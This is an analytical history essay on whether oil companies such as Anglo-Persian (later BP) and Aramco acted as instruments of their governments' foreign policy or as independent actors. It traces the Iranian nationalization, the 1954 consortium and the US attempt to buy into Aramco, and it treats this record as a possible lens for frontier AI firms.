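# Oil majors and national oil companies as tools and rivals of their governments' foreign policy, and what their record suggests about frontier AI firms

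## What it means for an oil company to serve or defy its government

For much of the twentieth century a handful of large companies produced, shipped and sold most of the oil in international trade. They were based chiefly in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and France, which needed foreign oil or expected to need it, and many of their wells were in countries such as Iran, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. Armies and economies depended on their oil. In 1944 the U.S. Senate declared adequate petroleum reserves "essential to our national security and economic welfare". A company's directors could advance or wreck a foreign policy by deciding whom to supply, how much oil to pump and what to pay for it. The historian Francesco Petrini (2014), in *Public Interest, Private Profits*, argues that the basic question about the industry is how far the interests of private companies coincide with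 national ones.

Every such company dealt with at least two governments. Its home government is that of the country where it is based or from which its owners control it, and a host government is that of a country where it operates. The company is an instrument of its home government if it does what that government wants because the government wants it. It is an independent actor if it follows its own aims in foreign affairs, whether or not they match the government's. A national champion is a company that a government owns, founds or favours to serve a national purpose. It can still be an independent actor, because ownership gives a government power over a company but does not show that the government used it. Frontier AI firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and people now ask whether they too are instruments of their governments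 or independent actors.

### The concession

A concession was a contract by which a host government gave a company the right to find, produce and sell the country's oil for a term of years. Some covered an entire country, according to PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers. Early concessions usually gave the company a large area for up to 99 years, with no duty to hand any of it back, according to UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency. The company had exclusive rights to every part of the oil business there, and the state had no role in management. In return, the company paid a royalty on each ton it produced.

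One early concession in al-Hasa, in eastern Arabia, covered 36,000 square miles for 75 years and required the company to begin exploring within nine months, according to the Middle East Institute. In 1933 the Saudi king granted Standard Oil of California a sixty-year concession, which he later enlarged to 444,000 square miles. US Senate investigators compared that area to Texas, Louisiana, Oklahoma and New Mexico combined in the 1975 report that opens with *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*. Payments could be modest. In a Persian Gulf document in the Qatar Digital Library's *Oil Concessions*, the company promises a sheikh 10,000 rupees a year until it finds oil in commercial quantities, then three and a half rupees a ton, a rate fixed for ten years.

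Under terms like these, the ruler's income rose and fell with the tonnage, which the company set. UNIDO calls the traditional concession "a State within a State". In *The Emergence of Private Authority in the Oil Industry*, Intakanok studies the Middle Eastern concessions of 1900 to 1960 as a transfer of public power into private hands.

After the Second World War, host governments got more of the oil money through fifty-fifty agreements, which split the profit on produced oil equally between company and government. These agreements began in Venezuela in 1948 and reached Saudi Arabia at the end of 1950. Oil & Gas Journal's *International Petroleum Agreements-1* explains that the host government collected its half mainly through an income tax, and that the Saudis counted the royalty as an advance payment of that tax. The companies kept full control over operations and prices.

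Splitting profits fifty-fifty required a price from which to calculate them. Host governments came to calculate the tax on the posted price, an official price that often differed from what buyers paid. If a barrel with a posted price of $1.80 costs 20 cents to produce, the profit on paper is $1.60 and the host government takes 80 cents. The company also keeps 80 cents if it sells at the posted price. If the market price drops to $1.40 but the posted price doesn't change, the company earns $1.20 before tax, still pays 80 cents, and keeps 40. When companies and governments quarreled over the posted price, they were therefore disputing who would absorb a change in the market. The profits to be divided were large. Petrini cites estimates that in 1960 a barrel from the Persian Gulf cost 18 cents to produce and sold for $1.63, while a Texan barrel cost $1.30 to produce.

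### The Seven Sisters, and why governments relied on them

Seven companies dominated the system: Standard Oil of New Jersey (Exxon), Standard Oil of New York (Mobil), Standard Oil of California (Socal, later Chevron), Texaco, Gulf, Royal Dutch Shell and BP. Historians usually credit the nickname "Seven Sisters" to Enrico Mattei, who ran Italy's state oil company. The three Standard companies were fragments of John D. Rockefeller's trust, which the US Supreme Court broke up in 1911. Shell was 60 percent Dutch and 40 percent British. Some writers count eight majors, adding the French company CFP. In the oil business, an "independent" is any company that is not one of the majors.

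By the US Federal Trade Commission's account, its staff concluded in the early 1950s that the seven oil majors controlled most foreign oil, refining, transport and marketing. The companies held the great Middle Eastern fields through joint ventures. Aramco, which produced Saudi oil, belonged in 1973 mainly to Exxon, Mobil, Texaco and Socal. Each of the seven was therefore both a competitor and a business partner of several others. A company with wells in many countries could also pump more in one country when production stopped in another.

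Governments left a good as important as oil to private firms partly because the arrangement worked for a long time. Oil was cheap and plentiful, and Petrini finds that consuming countries had few objections while it stayed that way. The companies supplied capital and technology, and they gave diplomats some distance from the bargaining. State Department officials told the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor of the US Congress, that the companies served as "buffers" between producing and consuming countries. According to GAO's *Issues Related To Foreign Sources Of Oil For The United States* (1974), the officials believed that this had kept ideology out of oil contracts and had kept industrial countries from using military strength to get oil on their own terms. British officials reasoned similarly. They had troops in the Persian Gulf and hoped that oil talks would look commercial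 if only company men conducted them.

Governments also knew less about oil than the companies did. The State Department's Office of Fuels and Energy had a staff of four when GAO looked at it in 1973. *Caught in Transition* (Kuiken, 2014) shows that the committees advising the British Cabinet on oil got most of their technical data from BP and Shell, and that from 1959 civil servants held secret monthly meetings, code-named "tea parties", with the heads of both companies.

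During the Second World War, the State Department considered foreign oil held by American companies to be as available for national security as oil the government owned. But the General Accounting Office found in 1974 that American oil companies had made no formal commitment to ship oil home, even in an emergency. Lord Rothschild, a former Shell executive who ran the British Cabinet's policy staff, warned the prime minister in 1972 that the companies' interests were "not necessarily identical with those of Governments".

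### What a home government could do to a company

The most direct way for a government to control an oil company is to own enough shares to vote on its decisions and put people on its board. The British Treasury, which first bought into BP's predecessor in 1914, held about 48 percent of BP around 1970 and could veto any decision it thought contrary to British interests. According to Kuiken, it never used this veto. Britain had no such stake in Shell, but under a 1946 agreement the Treasury supplied the company with foreign currency and so gained some control over how much foreign currency Shell had.

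Tax rules can be worth more to a company than a friendly shareholder. The important one here is the foreign tax credit, which subtracts tax paid abroad from tax owed at home, dollar for dollar. Suppose a company earns $100 in a host country that taxes profits at 50 percent, and its home country charges the same rate. With the credit, the $50 paid abroad cancels the $50 owed at home, so the home treasury loses as much as the host government collects. With a deduction, the company would subtract the $50 from its taxable income and still owe $25 at home. Petrini describes the American rule as a deduction, but it was a credit.

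American law also forbids competitors to fix prices or divide up markets, so it was risky for the majors to bargain as a bloc. The US Justice Department could reduce that risk by granting an antitrust waiver, a statement that it would not prosecute competitors for a particular joint action. Under President Kennedy, a lawyer for the majors asked for a waiver so that the Seven Sisters could consult each other. From 1962 the group met twice a year, at first to discuss Soviet oil exports. Because the department could also refuse a waiver or prosecute, it had some control over whether the companies could act together.

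Governments also protected their oil companies abroad. When the Dutch government planned to reserve a promising field in Sumatra for a company half owned by Royal Dutch Shell, the US State Department protested, and the Interior Department refused Shell a permit to explore public land in Utah. The Dutch sought a settlement in 1927, and American companies got into the Dutch East Indies. Military protection mattered most in the Persian Gulf, where Britain kept forces until 1971. Some local rulers liked having them there, but Arab nationalists did not.

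Apart from ownership and prosecution, these are favours, and a favour gives a government leverage only if the government can withdraw it without doing itself serious harm. A country that stops defending its company's wells, for example, may lose the oil too. Direct orders were also risky. State Department officials told GAO that if Washington overrode the companies' contracts with foreign buyers, it should expect trouble for the companies' refineries abroad and serious damage to its alliances.

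### What a host government could do

The wells were on the host government's soil, and the company could not move them. The government could limit production, as Kuwait did in 1972 when it held its main producer, owned by Gulf and BP, to 3 million barrels a day. Such a limit hurt a company with no other source of crude far more than it hurt a major. The government could also raise the posted price or the tax rate, and by 1973 the exporting countries were taking at least 55 percent of the companies' net profits. Or it could take some or all of the property. In 1972 several Arabian Peninsula states negotiated a 25 percent share in their concessions, due to rise to 51 percent by 1983. Libya expropriated BP's holdings in 1971 to retaliate against the British government, so a company could suffer for a policy it had not made.

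Home governments could do little to deter expropriation. From 1971 the United States threatened to cut off aid to any country that seized American property without compensation, but GAO observed that most of the big exporters received little or no aid. In June 1973 the oil consultant Walter Levy told British officials that the companies had no choice but to become increasingly subservient to the producing countries, because their profits and property depended on good relations there. If he was right, a company might come to serve a host government while its home government still thought of it as its own.

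### Four questions to ask of every case

1. *What did the home government want, and did it say so?* Officials who valued the companies as buffers had reason to leave a wish unspoken, and a company can act on a hint.
2. *What did the company do?* Cargoes, payments and signed contracts count for more here than what its chairman told the press.
3. *Would the company have done the same if nobody had asked?* Only the answer to this separates an instrument from an independent actor whose aims happen to match.
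4. *Who bore the cost?* It may have fallen on the company's shareholders, on taxpayers or consumers at home, or on people in the host country or a third one. A company that complies at someone else's expense has shown little about its loyalty.

The hardest question by far is what the company would have done anyway. In an invented example, a company based in Norland ships oil to Sudria. Sudria has not paid for its last four cargoes, so the directors decide to send no more on credit. A month later, Norland's foreign minister asks the company to stop shipping because Sudria has seized a border town. The next tanker stays in port, and newspapers report that the company has obeyed. The tanker would have stayed in port without the request, but outside observers could not tell, because they would have seen the same events if the company had stopped because of the request.

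Now suppose that Sudria settles its debts and offers a dollar a barrel above the market price, and the ship still does not sail. The company is giving up money, so the minister's request has become a much better explanation. The directors may be patriots or may fear losing a tax credit, but in both cases the company acts as it does because the government wants it to, and that makes it an instrument. Cases where a company's interests conflict with its government's instructions are therefore stronger evidence than even dramatic cases where the two agree. Minutes from before the request are also valuable evidence.

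A government's request may also have started with the company, and a company that carries out a policy it suggested is obeying only in a weak sense. A ministry that learns about oil from BP and Shell will tend to want what they think sensible. A 1973 Senate committee background paper, cited by GAO, found that American international oil policy had tended to mirror the industry's general interests and perceptions.

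In Norland, the finance minister needs foreign currency and asks the company to keep selling. Whatever the company does with its tanker, it obeys one minister and defies the other, and it can cite whichever one suits it. Real governments were often divided like this. The British Treasury, Ministry of Power and Foreign Office each wanted something different from the oil companies, and Kuiken finds that they often settled their disputes by adopting the companies' position as the compromise. In Washington, the GAO counted 64 offices, bureaus and commissions with energy programmes in fiscal year 1972.

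American departments could also work directly against each other, so an oil company that wanted to do as its government wished might have to choose which department to follow. In June 1952 President Truman ordered a grand jury investigation of the majors as a cartel. A government paper on the case, since published by the State Department, describes seven companies as controlling every major producing area outside the United States. In January 1953 the National Security Council resolved that the government should avoid harmful interference with the same companies, because the free world depended on their oil.

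## Anglo-Persian and the British government, 1914–1954

In 1914 the British government bought a majority of the votes in Anglo-Persian, an oil company that worked in Iran, which the British then called Persia. The government still held a majority in 1951, when Iran took over the company's wells and refinery. If ownership makes a company a tool of its home government, we should see it here.

The company grew out of a concession the shah granted to the financier William Knox D'Arcy in 1901. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*, D'Arcy got the exclusive right for sixty years to find and sell oil in all but five northern provinces of Persia. In return he promised £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in stock and 16 percent of each year's profits. His drillers struck a rich well in 1908, and the Anglo-Persian Oil Company took over the concession a year later. It became the Anglo-Iranian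 Oil Company in 1935 and British Petroleum, or BP, in December 1954.

### The bargain of 1914

By 1914 the Royal Navy had begun building or had adapted nearly 250 warships to run partly or wholly on oil, but Britain had very little oil of its own. That June Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, asked Parliament for £2.2 million to invest in Anglo-Persian (Hansard, *House of Commons*, 1914).

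Churchill worried more about the price of oil than about running out. He argued that Britain could get all the oil it wanted in wartime as long as it paid enough and its fleet controlled the sea. But in peacetime it had to buy in a market that Standard Oil and Royal Dutch Shell dominated. The Admiralty was paying more than double what it had paid a few years earlier, and it had to keep buying because ships built to burn only oil couldn't switch to coal. Anglo-Persian was one of the few British companies outside both groups, and Churchill feared that a larger company would absorb it.

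The Admiralty had at first wanted only a twenty-year supply contract. Such a contract would have made Anglo-Persian far more valuable, and Churchill argued that the state should share in the gain it would have created. As an owner, the Treasury would get back in profits some of what the navy paid for fuel.

The government put £2,000,000 into ordinary shares, £1,000 into preference shares and £199,000 into debentures (loans to the company), according to The Spectator of 30 May 1914. The company was to spend the money on pipelines, storage and other plant, and none of it went to buying out existing shareholders. The supply contract was secret, but Churchill told Parliament that it covered less than half of the navy's needs, at prices tied to the company's profits.

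Kuiken puts the government's stake at 51 percent and Encyclopaedia Iranica at 53. *Oil for British Navy*, a New Zealand newspaper report of July 1914 in the archive Papers Past, describes a government majority of 2,000 share votes. If each £1 share carried one vote, the government had 2,001,000 votes out of 4,000,000, or 50.03 percent. So 51 percent is a generous rounding, and 53 percent is too high for 1914. The government bought another three million shares in 1919, according to Hansard for 15 February 1955, and in 1952 it owned about 56 percent of the ordinary stock.

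It is less clear who first wanted the bargain. Henry (2021), in *Petroleum Politics and Persuasion*, argues that commercial lobbying by the company's managing director, Charles Greenway, drove the deal. His company needed capital and a large customer. But the government did not need much persuading. Churchill told Parliament that the Foreign Office, the Admiralty and the government of India had worked for years to keep Shell from swallowing the company. Both sides had reasons to want the deal, so the purchase alone doesn't show that either led the other.

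Some members of Parliament thought the investment reckless. In a later debate recorded in Hansard, Admiral Lord Charles Beresford called it a "gambling transaction", and others complained that they had to approve the money without knowing the price of the oil. George Lloyd asked the better question of whether the government intended to defend the investment and everything that came with it. Churchill had already told the House that neither the Persian government nor its people were "capable of pursuing a prolonged or formidable policy of hostility towards us".

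The First World War began within weeks of the vote and answered Lloyd's question. After tribesmen attacked the pipeline at German instigation, the British extended their control of southern Iran and raised a force, the South Persia Rifles, to protect the oil.

### The Bradbury letter and the unused veto

Under the agreement, the Treasury named two directors to the company's board, one of them to represent the Admiralty. Either director could veto any resolution of the board or its committees. The other directors could appeal a veto only to the Treasury and the Admiralty.

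A veto this wide might well have worried investors. On 20 May 1914 Sir John Bradbury, a senior Treasury official, wrote to the company that the government would interfere in the ordinary running of the business as little as possible and use the veto only on matters of general policy. He gave as examples company activities that affected foreign, naval or military policy; a sale of the company or a change in its status; the siting of new wells; and sales of oil that went to foreigners or put the navy's supply at risk. He added that this was an assurance, not a binding agreement. The government did not publish the letter until it appeared in Hansard for 26 March 1929.

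The letter promised that the government would keep out of the company's business except where foreign policy was involved, though people often forget the exception. A quarrel with Iran over the concession affected foreign policy, so nothing in the letter prevented the government from intervening.

Ministers nevertheless found the promise useful when they did not want to act. In 1928 a member of Parliament asked what instructions the government directors had received about a rise in petrol prices. Churchill, by then Chancellor of the Exchequer, replied that the government was "under obligation not to interfere in the commercial management" of the company (Hansard, 26 June 1928). In 1914 he had recommended the purchase as a "powerful controlling influence as regards price", though he was speaking then of fuel for the navy.

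The British government never used its veto. The board may never have proposed anything the government opposed, or the threat of a veto may have led directors to sound out the Treasury in private and drop whatever it disliked. Or the government may have been too poorly informed or too comfortable to use its power. The board's minutes would show no veto in any of these cases, so its absence is poor evidence for any one of them.

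The company's conduct when its interests conflicted with the government's is better evidence of their relationship. *Attempting to Reconcile the Irreconcilable* describes how, after 1918, the company's subsidiaries manipulated transfer prices to help reduce its tax bills. Setting these prices, which one part of a company charges another, high or low can shift profit to wherever taxes are lowest. The company was therefore looking for ways to pay less tax even though its largest shareholder was a treasury, which suggests their interests were not perfectly aligned.

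The government had good financial reasons to leave the managers alone. The yearly figures in Hansard's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* put the government's income from its holding between 1914 and March 1929 at a total of about £6.6 million. It had invested £5.2 million, and by the end of that period the holding was worth £34.9 million.

The veto was also poorly suited to the later dispute with Iran, because it let the government block board resolutions but not force the board to pass one, such as an offer of more money to Iran. For that, the government would have needed a majority of the directors. Churchill said in 1914 that it could appoint a majority if it liked, but it never did. According to Hansard for 27 November 1952, it still named only two of the twelve directors.

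The government's relationship with the company probably reflected weakness on the government's part more than harmony between them, though ministers chose that weakness. They had bought the power to direct the company and then lost the habit of using it. Little of that power was left by 1973, as Edward Heath found when he demanded special treatment for Britain from BP.

### The dispute with Reza Shah, 1932–33

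During the First World War the company blamed Iran for damage to its pipeline, which it estimated at £614,000, and withheld royalties. Sydney Armitage-Smith, a British Treasury official, investigated the dispute and found the company at fault. The company dropped its claim and paid Iran £1 million. The British government was the company's largest shareholder, so the finding shows that the two did not always act together. But Armitage-Smith also proposed an interpretation of the concession, which the company accepted. The Iranians thought it would reduce their share of the profits from the company's operations abroad, and the Iranian prime minister never submitted it to the Majlis, Iran's parliament. Encyclopaedia Iranica reports that the company acted as if it were in force.

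The British government also did not defend every arrangement that suited the company. The company's refinery stood on land controlled by Shaikh Khaz'al, a local Arab chief whose cooperation the British had bought in 1909. In 1924 Khaz'al counted on British protection against Reza Khan, an army officer who was bringing the provinces under central control. The British did not protect him, and the company's main area of operations came under the government in Tehran.

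After Reza Khan became shah, his government wanted better terms from the company. In June 1932, during the Depression, the company told Iran that its royalties for 1931 would be £366,782. The company paid Britain nearly £1 million in income tax for the same period. That November, Iran cancelled the D'Arcy concession. The British government rejected the cancellation and took the dispute to the League of Nations. Iran and the company then negotiated a new sixty-year concession, which the Majlis ratified in 1933.

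On paper, Iran gained a good deal from the new concession, which covered only 100,000 square miles, required a yearly payment in place of Iranian income tax and guaranteed Iran at least £750,000 more. Encyclopaedia Iranica still judges it a bad bargain. The company chose which 100,000 square miles to keep, paid no import duties and had its rights extended from 1961 to 1993. Iran also gave up the right to annul the agreement by passing a law, and Britain would rely on that in 1951. In return, Iran could send a delegate to board meetings about its relations with the company, according to a text of the concession in the Qatar Digital Library's file *Persia. Anglo-Persian Oil Company. Relations with Persian Govt.*. The delegate could listen and ask for information but, unlike the two British directors, had no veto.

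In this dispute the government advocated for the company. Both wanted the concession to survive, so the episode is weak evidence of which was serving the other.

Oil production fell when the Second World War began, and in 1940 the company agreed to pay Iran at least £4 million a year for two years. The British government agreed to pay half the cost of topping up Iran's income. When the government stopped, the company's chairman, William Fraser, wrote to the Foreign Office to complain that it should have kept to the even split for longer. His letter is in the Qatar Digital Library's file *Persia. Relations with H.M.G. Anglo-Persian Oil Company*. For a time at least, London had paid to keep Iran content because it needed the oil and Iran's goodwill during the war.

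### Why the company resisted fifty-fifty

In 1947 the Majlis urged the Iranian government to restore the country's rights in the southern oilfields. After long talks, the company and the government signed the Supplemental Agreement in July 1949. It raised the royalty from four shillings a ton to six and improved some other terms, but it left the 1933 concession in place.

In *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran*, the company said that the negotiators had discussed a fifty-fifty split but dropped it in favor of larger payments under the existing method. It insisted that its terms were at least as generous as those of other companies in the Middle East. That may have been true of the payments in a particular year, but unlike a half share of the profit, a royalty per ton does not rise with the price of oil.

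Iranians had reason to want a share of the profit. Between 1912 and 1951 the company exported 338 million tons of their oil and paid Iran £118 million, about seven shillings a ton, according to figures in Encyclopaedia Iranica. Over the same years it paid the British government £175 million in tax and £49 million in dividends, together nearly twice what it paid Iran.

The gap may have been wider still by 1950. Richard Stokes, a British minister who dealt with the company in 1951, heard that it had made a profit of about £170 million in 1950, 60 percent of it from Iranian oil. If those figures are right, half of that year's profit on Iranian oil was about £51 million, more than two-fifths of everything the company paid Iran in thirty-nine years.

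The company had another reason to resist that its American rivals did not share. When Aramco accepted fifty-fifty in Saudi Arabia at the end of 1950, American taxpayers covered much of the cost. Petrini notes that the British government made a similar tax concession only in 1955. Until then, a British company that gave its host government half of the profit would probably have had to cover more of the cost itself. The British government could have removed this obstacle by giving up some tax revenue.

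News of the Saudi agreement strengthened the Iranian opponents of the Supplemental Agreement. The prime minister, General Ali Razmara, had pressed the company for a better offer, and early in 1951 the company proposed talks on an equal share. It also agreed to advance Iran £5 million at once and £2 million a month for the rest of the year. But neither the Majlis nor the public learned of the proposal at the time. On 7 March an assassin killed Razmara, and within two weeks both houses of parliament had voted to nationalize the oil industry.

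On 2 July 1951, according to Hansard, British ministers told Parliament that Anglo-Iranian "is not bound to seek the permission of the Foreign Office" before making proposals to Iran, but in the same answer they described the closest possible contact with the company. In 1952 a member of Parliament asked what the two government directors had reported about the looming crisis, and the minister, Reginald Maudling, would not say. Either the directors had not warned the Treasury, in which case it is unclear what purpose they served, or they had and ministers ignored them.

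### The Bridges letter and nationalization

On 12 April 1951, three weeks after the vote, Sir Edward Bridges of the Treasury wrote to the company (the text is in Hansard for 16 February 1977). He said the government was concerned about events in Iran because of its own large financial interest and the company's importance to the economy of Britain and the sterling area, the group of countries that kept their reserves in pounds. Britain was short of dollars after the war, so a company that produced oil for pounds and sold some of it for other currencies was extremely valuable.

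Bridges saw no need to change the terms of the Bradbury letter. He asked the company to keep the government in close touch with its general policy and to consult it "in good time" about anything likely to affect its position in Iran. This was a mild request from a majority shareholder with a veto on matters of foreign policy, and it suggests that the government had not always been consulted soon enough.

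On 28 April 1951 the Majlis passed a law to carry out the nationalization, and Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the campaign for it, became prime minister. The law required the government to dispossess the company at once. It also allowed the government to set aside up to 25 percent of current oil revenue, after expenses, to meet the company's claims, according to Hansard for 11 June 1951.

Britain sued Iran at the International Court of Justice on 26 May. In its request for temporary protection, it claimed that Britain itself had a right to have Iran treat a British company according to international law and the 1933 concession. Iran replied that the case arose from the "greed and selfishness" of an English company and lay outside the Court's powers. In July 1952 the Court agreed that it had no jurisdiction, because the concession was a contract between Iran and a foreign corporation, not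 a treaty between governments. For the purposes of the case, the company was a private party, even though the British state owned most of it.

In June 1951 the company offered to accept nationalization in name. Its assets would pass to an Iranian national company, which would let a new Anglo-Iranian subsidiary use them, according to *Blind To the Needs of Their Country*, a document on the website The Mossadegh Project. In August Stokes led a British mission to Tehran with a similar plan, under which a British-run organization could buy large quantities of Iranian oil for twenty-five years. Iran rejected both plans, which would have given it title to its oil industry but left the British with most of the control.

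Stokes, a member of the government, came home uneasy about the company he had been negotiating for, which the government mostly owned. He wrote to the prime minister, Clement Attlee, that Fraser had refused to give him a copy of the company's 1950 balance sheet because it "had not been submitted to his Directors" (*Richard Stokes' Frank Letter to Clement Attlee*, The Mossadegh Project).

### Boycott, force and the coup

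Iran could now produce oil but hardly sell it. The company claimed that it still owned the oil from its former wells and threatened to sue anyone who bought it, and the British government used threats and what Encyclopaedia Iranica calls "effective blockade measures" against exports. Only a few buyers got oil out, among them the Japanese company Idemitsu. The other majors stayed away, and they had reason to do so whether or not they were loyal to British policy. They didn't want other host governments to see nationalization succeed, and they could sell more of their own oil while Iran sold almost none.

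Attlee's government also considered sending troops to hold the refinery at Abadan. In late September 1951 the Cabinet decided against it, chiefly because the United States would not support the use of force and Britain could not risk a break with Washington. The last British staff left Abadan in early October. The company had the most to gain from a landing, so the decision is good evidence that the company did not simply dictate government policy.

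The boycott hurt Iran far more than it hurt the company. Iran lost most of its oil revenue. Anglo-Iranian had no income from Iran in 1952 but still made a net profit of £24.4 million, almost the same as the year before, and raised its ordinary dividend from 30 to 35 percent, according to Papers Past's *£24,000,000 Profit Last Year*. The dividend on the government's £11.25 million of ordinary stock came to about £3.9 million before tax.

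In 1952 Churchill, prime minister again, and President Truman offered a compromise. Britain would relax its restrictions, the Court would settle the compensation, and the United States would give Iran $10 million. Mossadegh was willing to let the Court decide, but he wanted compensation calculated differently and wanted back payments from the company. Britain refused, and in October Iran broke off diplomatic relations. American and British intelligence officers then worked with Mossadegh's Iranian opponents to remove him, and on 19 August 1953 a coup brought down his government.

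### Who led whom

The coup can make the whole crisis look like the work of a greedy company that got its government into a fight, and Petrini comes close to this view. He argues that the company's refusal to compromise led to nationalization, and that the British government, which had not taken part in the negotiations, then ended up defending the company's interests. He cites BP's historian James Bamberg, who saw a contradiction in the 1914 arrangement because the government had given up the right to interfere in the company's normal affairs, even though those affairs could matter a great deal to the government.

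Fraser's treatment of Stokes supports this view, as does the Bridges letter's request for earlier consultation. But "outside the negotiations" is too strong. *Persian Oil* (UK Cabinet, 1951), a Foreign Office paper dated 20 April, before Mossadegh came to power, mentions "constant talks" with the company about a new agreement. More importantly, the government had kept the right to intervene in the company's affairs on matters of foreign policy and had two representatives on its board, so any ignorance of what the company was doing in Iran was the government's own choice.

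The rival view is that London defended its own interests and would have done so whoever ran the company. Bridges named those interests, and the tax receipts also support this view. It explains the later part of the crisis well. The company could not have blockaded Iran or sent intelligence officers to Tehran, and when sending troops would have served the company's interests, the Cabinet decided against it for its own reasons.

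It explains the years before March 1951 less well, because the government's interests then conflicted. Its interest in a steady supply of oil that could be bought in pounds should have led it to push the company to settle with Iran early, even at a high price. But its interest in tax revenue gave it less reason to do so, since a larger payment to Iran would probably have meant less for the Treasury. These divided aims made it easy for London to leave the bargaining to Fraser.

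Each view fits a different period. Until early 1951 the company acted independently, and its slowness to offer a share of the profits did much to cause the crisis. After that the government took up the company's cause. But the government could have restrained the company throughout, so "dragged" is the wrong word for how it became involved.

### The consortium of 1954

After the coup, Washington wanted Iranian oil back on the market so that the new government would have money to survive. Anglo-Iranian was too hated in Iran to return alone, and only the other majors could sell so much oil. But the American companies were reluctant, because they had increased production in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait during the boycott. Every barrel they now took from Iran might mean one fewer from those countries, whose rulers expected their income to grow.

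The American companies also had legal trouble at home over the kind of cooperation that a consortium required. The staff of the Federal Trade Commission finished a report on them, *The International Petroleum Cartel*, in 1951. A Senate committee published it in August 1952 (not November 1951, as Petrini says), after a dispute over whether it should stay secret. By then Truman had already ordered the grand jury investigation of the majors.

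In January 1953, days before leaving office, the Truman administration replaced the criminal case with a civil one, so the companies no longer risked convictions, only court orders about how they did business. Eisenhower's administration kept to that decision. Truman's change came seven months before the coup, so a consortium can't have been the immediate reason for it. The National Security Council's concern for the companies' role in supplying the free world is a better explanation.

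Petrini writes that the US government later shelved the antitrust case so that the majors could consult each other about Iran. In January 1954 the Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, advised that American companies could join the proposed Iranian consortium without breaking the antitrust laws. His advice gave the companies legal protection for a joint venture that they might otherwise have had to defend in court.

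Anglo-Iranian took 40 percent of the consortium, Shell 14 and the French company CFP 6, according to *William Fraser's Statement To AIOC Stockholders*, on The Mossadegh Project. The remaining 40 percent went to five American companies, at 8 percent each: Standard Oil of New Jersey, Standard Oil of California, Mobil, Texaco and Gulf. In 1955 each of the five gave up one percentage point to a group of smaller American firms.

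The American majors had joined a venture they did not much want because their government asked them to, which by the usual test makes them its instruments. But in return they got a large share of Iran's oil and a much weaker antitrust case against them, and they may have exaggerated their reluctance in order to get better terms.

Anglo-Iranian lost its monopoly but was well compensated. Besides its 40 percent share, it was to receive £25 million from Iran and about £214 million from the other members over several years, according to *William Fraser's Announcement To Stockholders*. The British government, its largest shareholder, also did well, with a holding worth about £201 million in November 1954, according to Hansard for 9 November. Iran got its oil revenue back, but foreign companies again ran the fields it had nationalized.

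## Aramco and the American government, 1943–1950

In 1943 the US government tried to buy a large share of the company that held the Saudi oil concession, as Britain had done with another oil company in 1914. Standard Oil of California (Socal) and Texaco, which each owned half of the company, refused to sell. The company was renamed the Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco, in January 1944. In 1950 Aramco agreed to give the Saudi king half of its profits, and the US Treasury bore most of the cost.

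### The companies ask for help

Oil companies first brought the American government into Saudi Arabia. King Ibn Saud depended on oil royalties and the spending of pilgrims to Mecca, and the Second World War reduced both. The company advanced him almost $3 million in 1940, and in January 1941 he demanded $6 million more. That April James Moffett, a Socal vice president, asked President Roosevelt to lend the king the money. He argued that Ibn Saud was strongly pro-Ally and that the company could not go on "financing an independent country", as Senate investigators recount in *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*.

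Roosevelt replied that the law did not allow it. He instead arranged for Britain to pass on some of the aid it received from America, and from 1941 to 1943 the British gave the king about $34 million. Socal and Texaco began to worry that Ibn Saud would thank Britain by giving it the concession. In February 1943 Texaco's chairman, W. S. S. Rodgers, offered to set aside an oil reserve from which the US government could buy cheaply if it aided the king directly. On 18 February Roosevelt declared the defense of Saudi Arabia vital to the defense of the United States, which made the kingdom eligible for Lend-Lease, the American program of wartime aid.

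### The Petroleum Reserves Corporation

The State Department would have settled for Rodgers's cheap oil, but Harold Ickes, the secretary of the interior and wartime petroleum administrator, wanted to buy the company. A shortage of aviation fuel had kept American planes out of combat that winter. In a letter that Petrini quotes, the navy secretary, Frank Knox, wrote in May that the country could "no longer safely leave its foreign oil security" to private enterprise alone. In June the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked Roosevelt for a government corporation that could acquire oil reserves abroad.

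Roosevelt created the Petroleum Reserves Corporation on 30 June 1943, with Ickes as its president. On 2 and 3 August Ickes met Rodgers and the president of Socal and asked to buy the whole Saudi concession at cost. Herbert Feis, who took part for the State Department, later said that the oilmen had got something much bigger than they were looking for.

Ickes then lowered his demand twice. Murray told his superiors at the State Department, in *Memorandum by the Adviser on Political Relations*, that the Corporation next discussed a majority of the stock and finally one-third, which would have left Socal and Texaco with a third each. The owners rejected that as well.

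The companies resisted a sale for several reasons. They had spent heavily in Arabia and earned little so far, so selling at cost would have meant giving up the profits just before they came. They also feared that a partnership with the government would put them "at war" with the rest of the oil industry. American Heritage's *The Tyranny Of Oil* (2026) adds that they grew more stubborn as the Allies drove the Germans out of Africa and the danger to the concession faded. They had also already secured the American aid to the king that they had sought. Roosevelt could hardly stop that aid after calling Saudi Arabia's defense vital, so it gave Ickes little to bargain with.

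On 3 November the Corporation's directors ended the talks, and their minutes record "deep regret" that the company's representatives had not appreciated the government's help. Ickes still hoped to revive the purchase, but the State Department wanted an oil agreement with Britain first, and Murray warned that buying into the company might conflict with it. Secretary of State Cordell Hull had joined in the original request for the Corporation, but in *The Secretary of State to the Secretary of the Interior* he told Ickes that the department had become increasingly concerned and that the public knew the main points of the Corporation's decisions. In January 1944 the department advised against further talks. Ickes objected that Ibn Saud had told Socal's representatives he would welcome the US government as a part owner, which, if true, meant that the obstacles were all on the American side.

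During the war, the government told the owners plainly what it wanted, and they refused without penalty. This is strong evidence that the company was an independent actor. Ralph (1972) concluded in *US Middle East Oil*, a US Army War College study, that the company apparently had more influence in Congress than the executive branch did. But the State Department had never much wanted the purchase, which also helped the owners.

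### The pipeline and the oil agreement

Officials soon began to retreat. Under a 1944 proposal in the State Department's papers, the Corporation would announce that it did not mean to force the government into private business. The government would also release steel for a refinery that the company would build in Saudi Arabia with its own money.

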